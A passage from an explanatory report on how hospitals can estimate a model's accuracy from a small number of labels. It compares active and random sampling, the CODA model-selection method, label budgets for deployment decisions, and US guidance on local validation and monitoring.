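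*Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (Zhu, Wu and Xu, 2026) reports a similar pattern for another active method, which starts from the model's own confidence. On CIFAR-100, increasing the number of labels from 20 to 80 reduced its root-mean-square error only from 8.9 to 7.4 points, while random sampling's error fell from 9.8 to 5.0. On a collection of newsgroup texts, the active method's error stayed at 3.4 points, while random sampling's fell from 10.9 to 5.0 but remained higher.

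Zhu and colleagues argue that the root-mean-square error can hide such a bias, while a significance test can reject a method for a bias too small to matter. The two criteria disagreed about which method was better in 22 of 30 comparisons. They propose setting a tolerance and testing whether a method's average estimate over many runs falls within it. Passing this test doesn't show how far off a single estimate might be. By their figures, random sampling with 20 labels would pass on the newsgroup texts with a tolerance of 3 points, although a single estimate is typically off by 11.

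Labels can also help a hospital choose between models. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) presents CODA, a method that starts from the models' consensus and repeatedly requests the label that should reveal most about which model is best. In more than half of 26 tasks, CODA found a model within 1 point of the best with fewer than 25 labels. The table shows how far the chosen model was below the best one, averaged over the first 100 labels.

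| Target data | Random labels | CODA |
|---|---|---|
| FMoW, five regions pooled | 1.9 points | 0.7 points |
| iWildCam, 48 cameras pooled | 2.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Camelyon17, one hospital | 1.8 points | 2.9 points |
| CivilComments | 1.4 points | 3.2 points |

CODA did worse than labeling randomly chosen patches at the Camelyon17 hospital, the only single site in the table. Kay and colleagues attribute its failure on CivilComments to unequal class frequencies and biased models, but the Camelyon17 patches are balanced between classes. The consensus among models may have been misleading at that hospital, since ranking models by their agreement also worked badly there in *ODP-Bench*. None of these studies reports results for individual cameras.

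### Deploy, refuse or label more

Suppose a hospital requires 80% accuracy. It could deploy the model if the whole 95% interval is above 80%, reject it if the whole interval is below, and otherwise label more cases. After labeling 100 randomly chosen cases, it would deploy the model if at least 87 predictions were right and reject it if 71 or fewer were. The hospital should decide in advance when to check, because checking after every label makes a wrong decision by chance more likely.

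The number of labels required depends on how far the model's accuracy is from the threshold. It is typically about 35 if the true accuracy is 90%, 200 if it is 85% and 1,400 if it is 82%. Collecting 1,400 labels is rarely worth the effort, because a model just above the threshold is hardly better than one just below it.

The value of labels also depends on what the model would replace, and it is higher when the label-free estimate is less reliable. Suppose current practice is right for 80% of 10,000 patients a year, and the label-free estimate of the model's accuracy is 85%. If the estimate's error is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, there is a 16% chance that the model is worse than current practice. Knowing the model's true accuracy before deciding whether to adopt it would prevent about 40 mistakes a year on average. With a standard deviation of 15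 points, the chance is 37%, and knowing the true accuracy would prevent about 380 mistakes a year.

This calculation counts all mistakes equally. If missing an ill patient is much worse than a false alarm, the hospital needs to know the model's sensitivity, which takes more labels to estimate when the disease is rare. At 5% prevalence, 400 random labels include about 20 ill patients. For a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the interval is about ±18 points for sensitivity and ±3 for specificity. Narrowing the sensitivity interval to ±7 points would require about 125 ill patients, or 2,500 random labels.

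A hospital that can't obtain labels has weaker options. It can rely on a guaranteed minimum accuracy, which is often too low to justify deployment, or it can withhold predictions when estimated accuracy is low, as REFIT does for badly placed sensors.

### Guidance on local validation

In June 2025, the Joint Commission (2025), which sets standards for US healthcare organisations, announced a partnership with the nonprofit Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). They released their first guidance on responsible use of AI that September. CHAI describes the guidance as high-level recommendations, including "appropriate local validation" and monitoring, that each organisation can interpret flexibly. A summary in the medical journal JAMA, *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), lists testing on local data, auditing regularly for bias and asking vendors for information about bias.

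The guidance is voluntary, but Yoo, Ratican and colleagues note in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that it matches themes in guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices.

A hospital could monitor accuracy by labeling a few random cases every month. At 85% accuracy, 20 labels a month would give an interval of ±16 points for each month and ±4.5 points for the whole year, if accuracy stayed the same. A moderate fall could therefore go unnoticed for months. Label-free tests for harmful shift could indicate when to label an extra batch.
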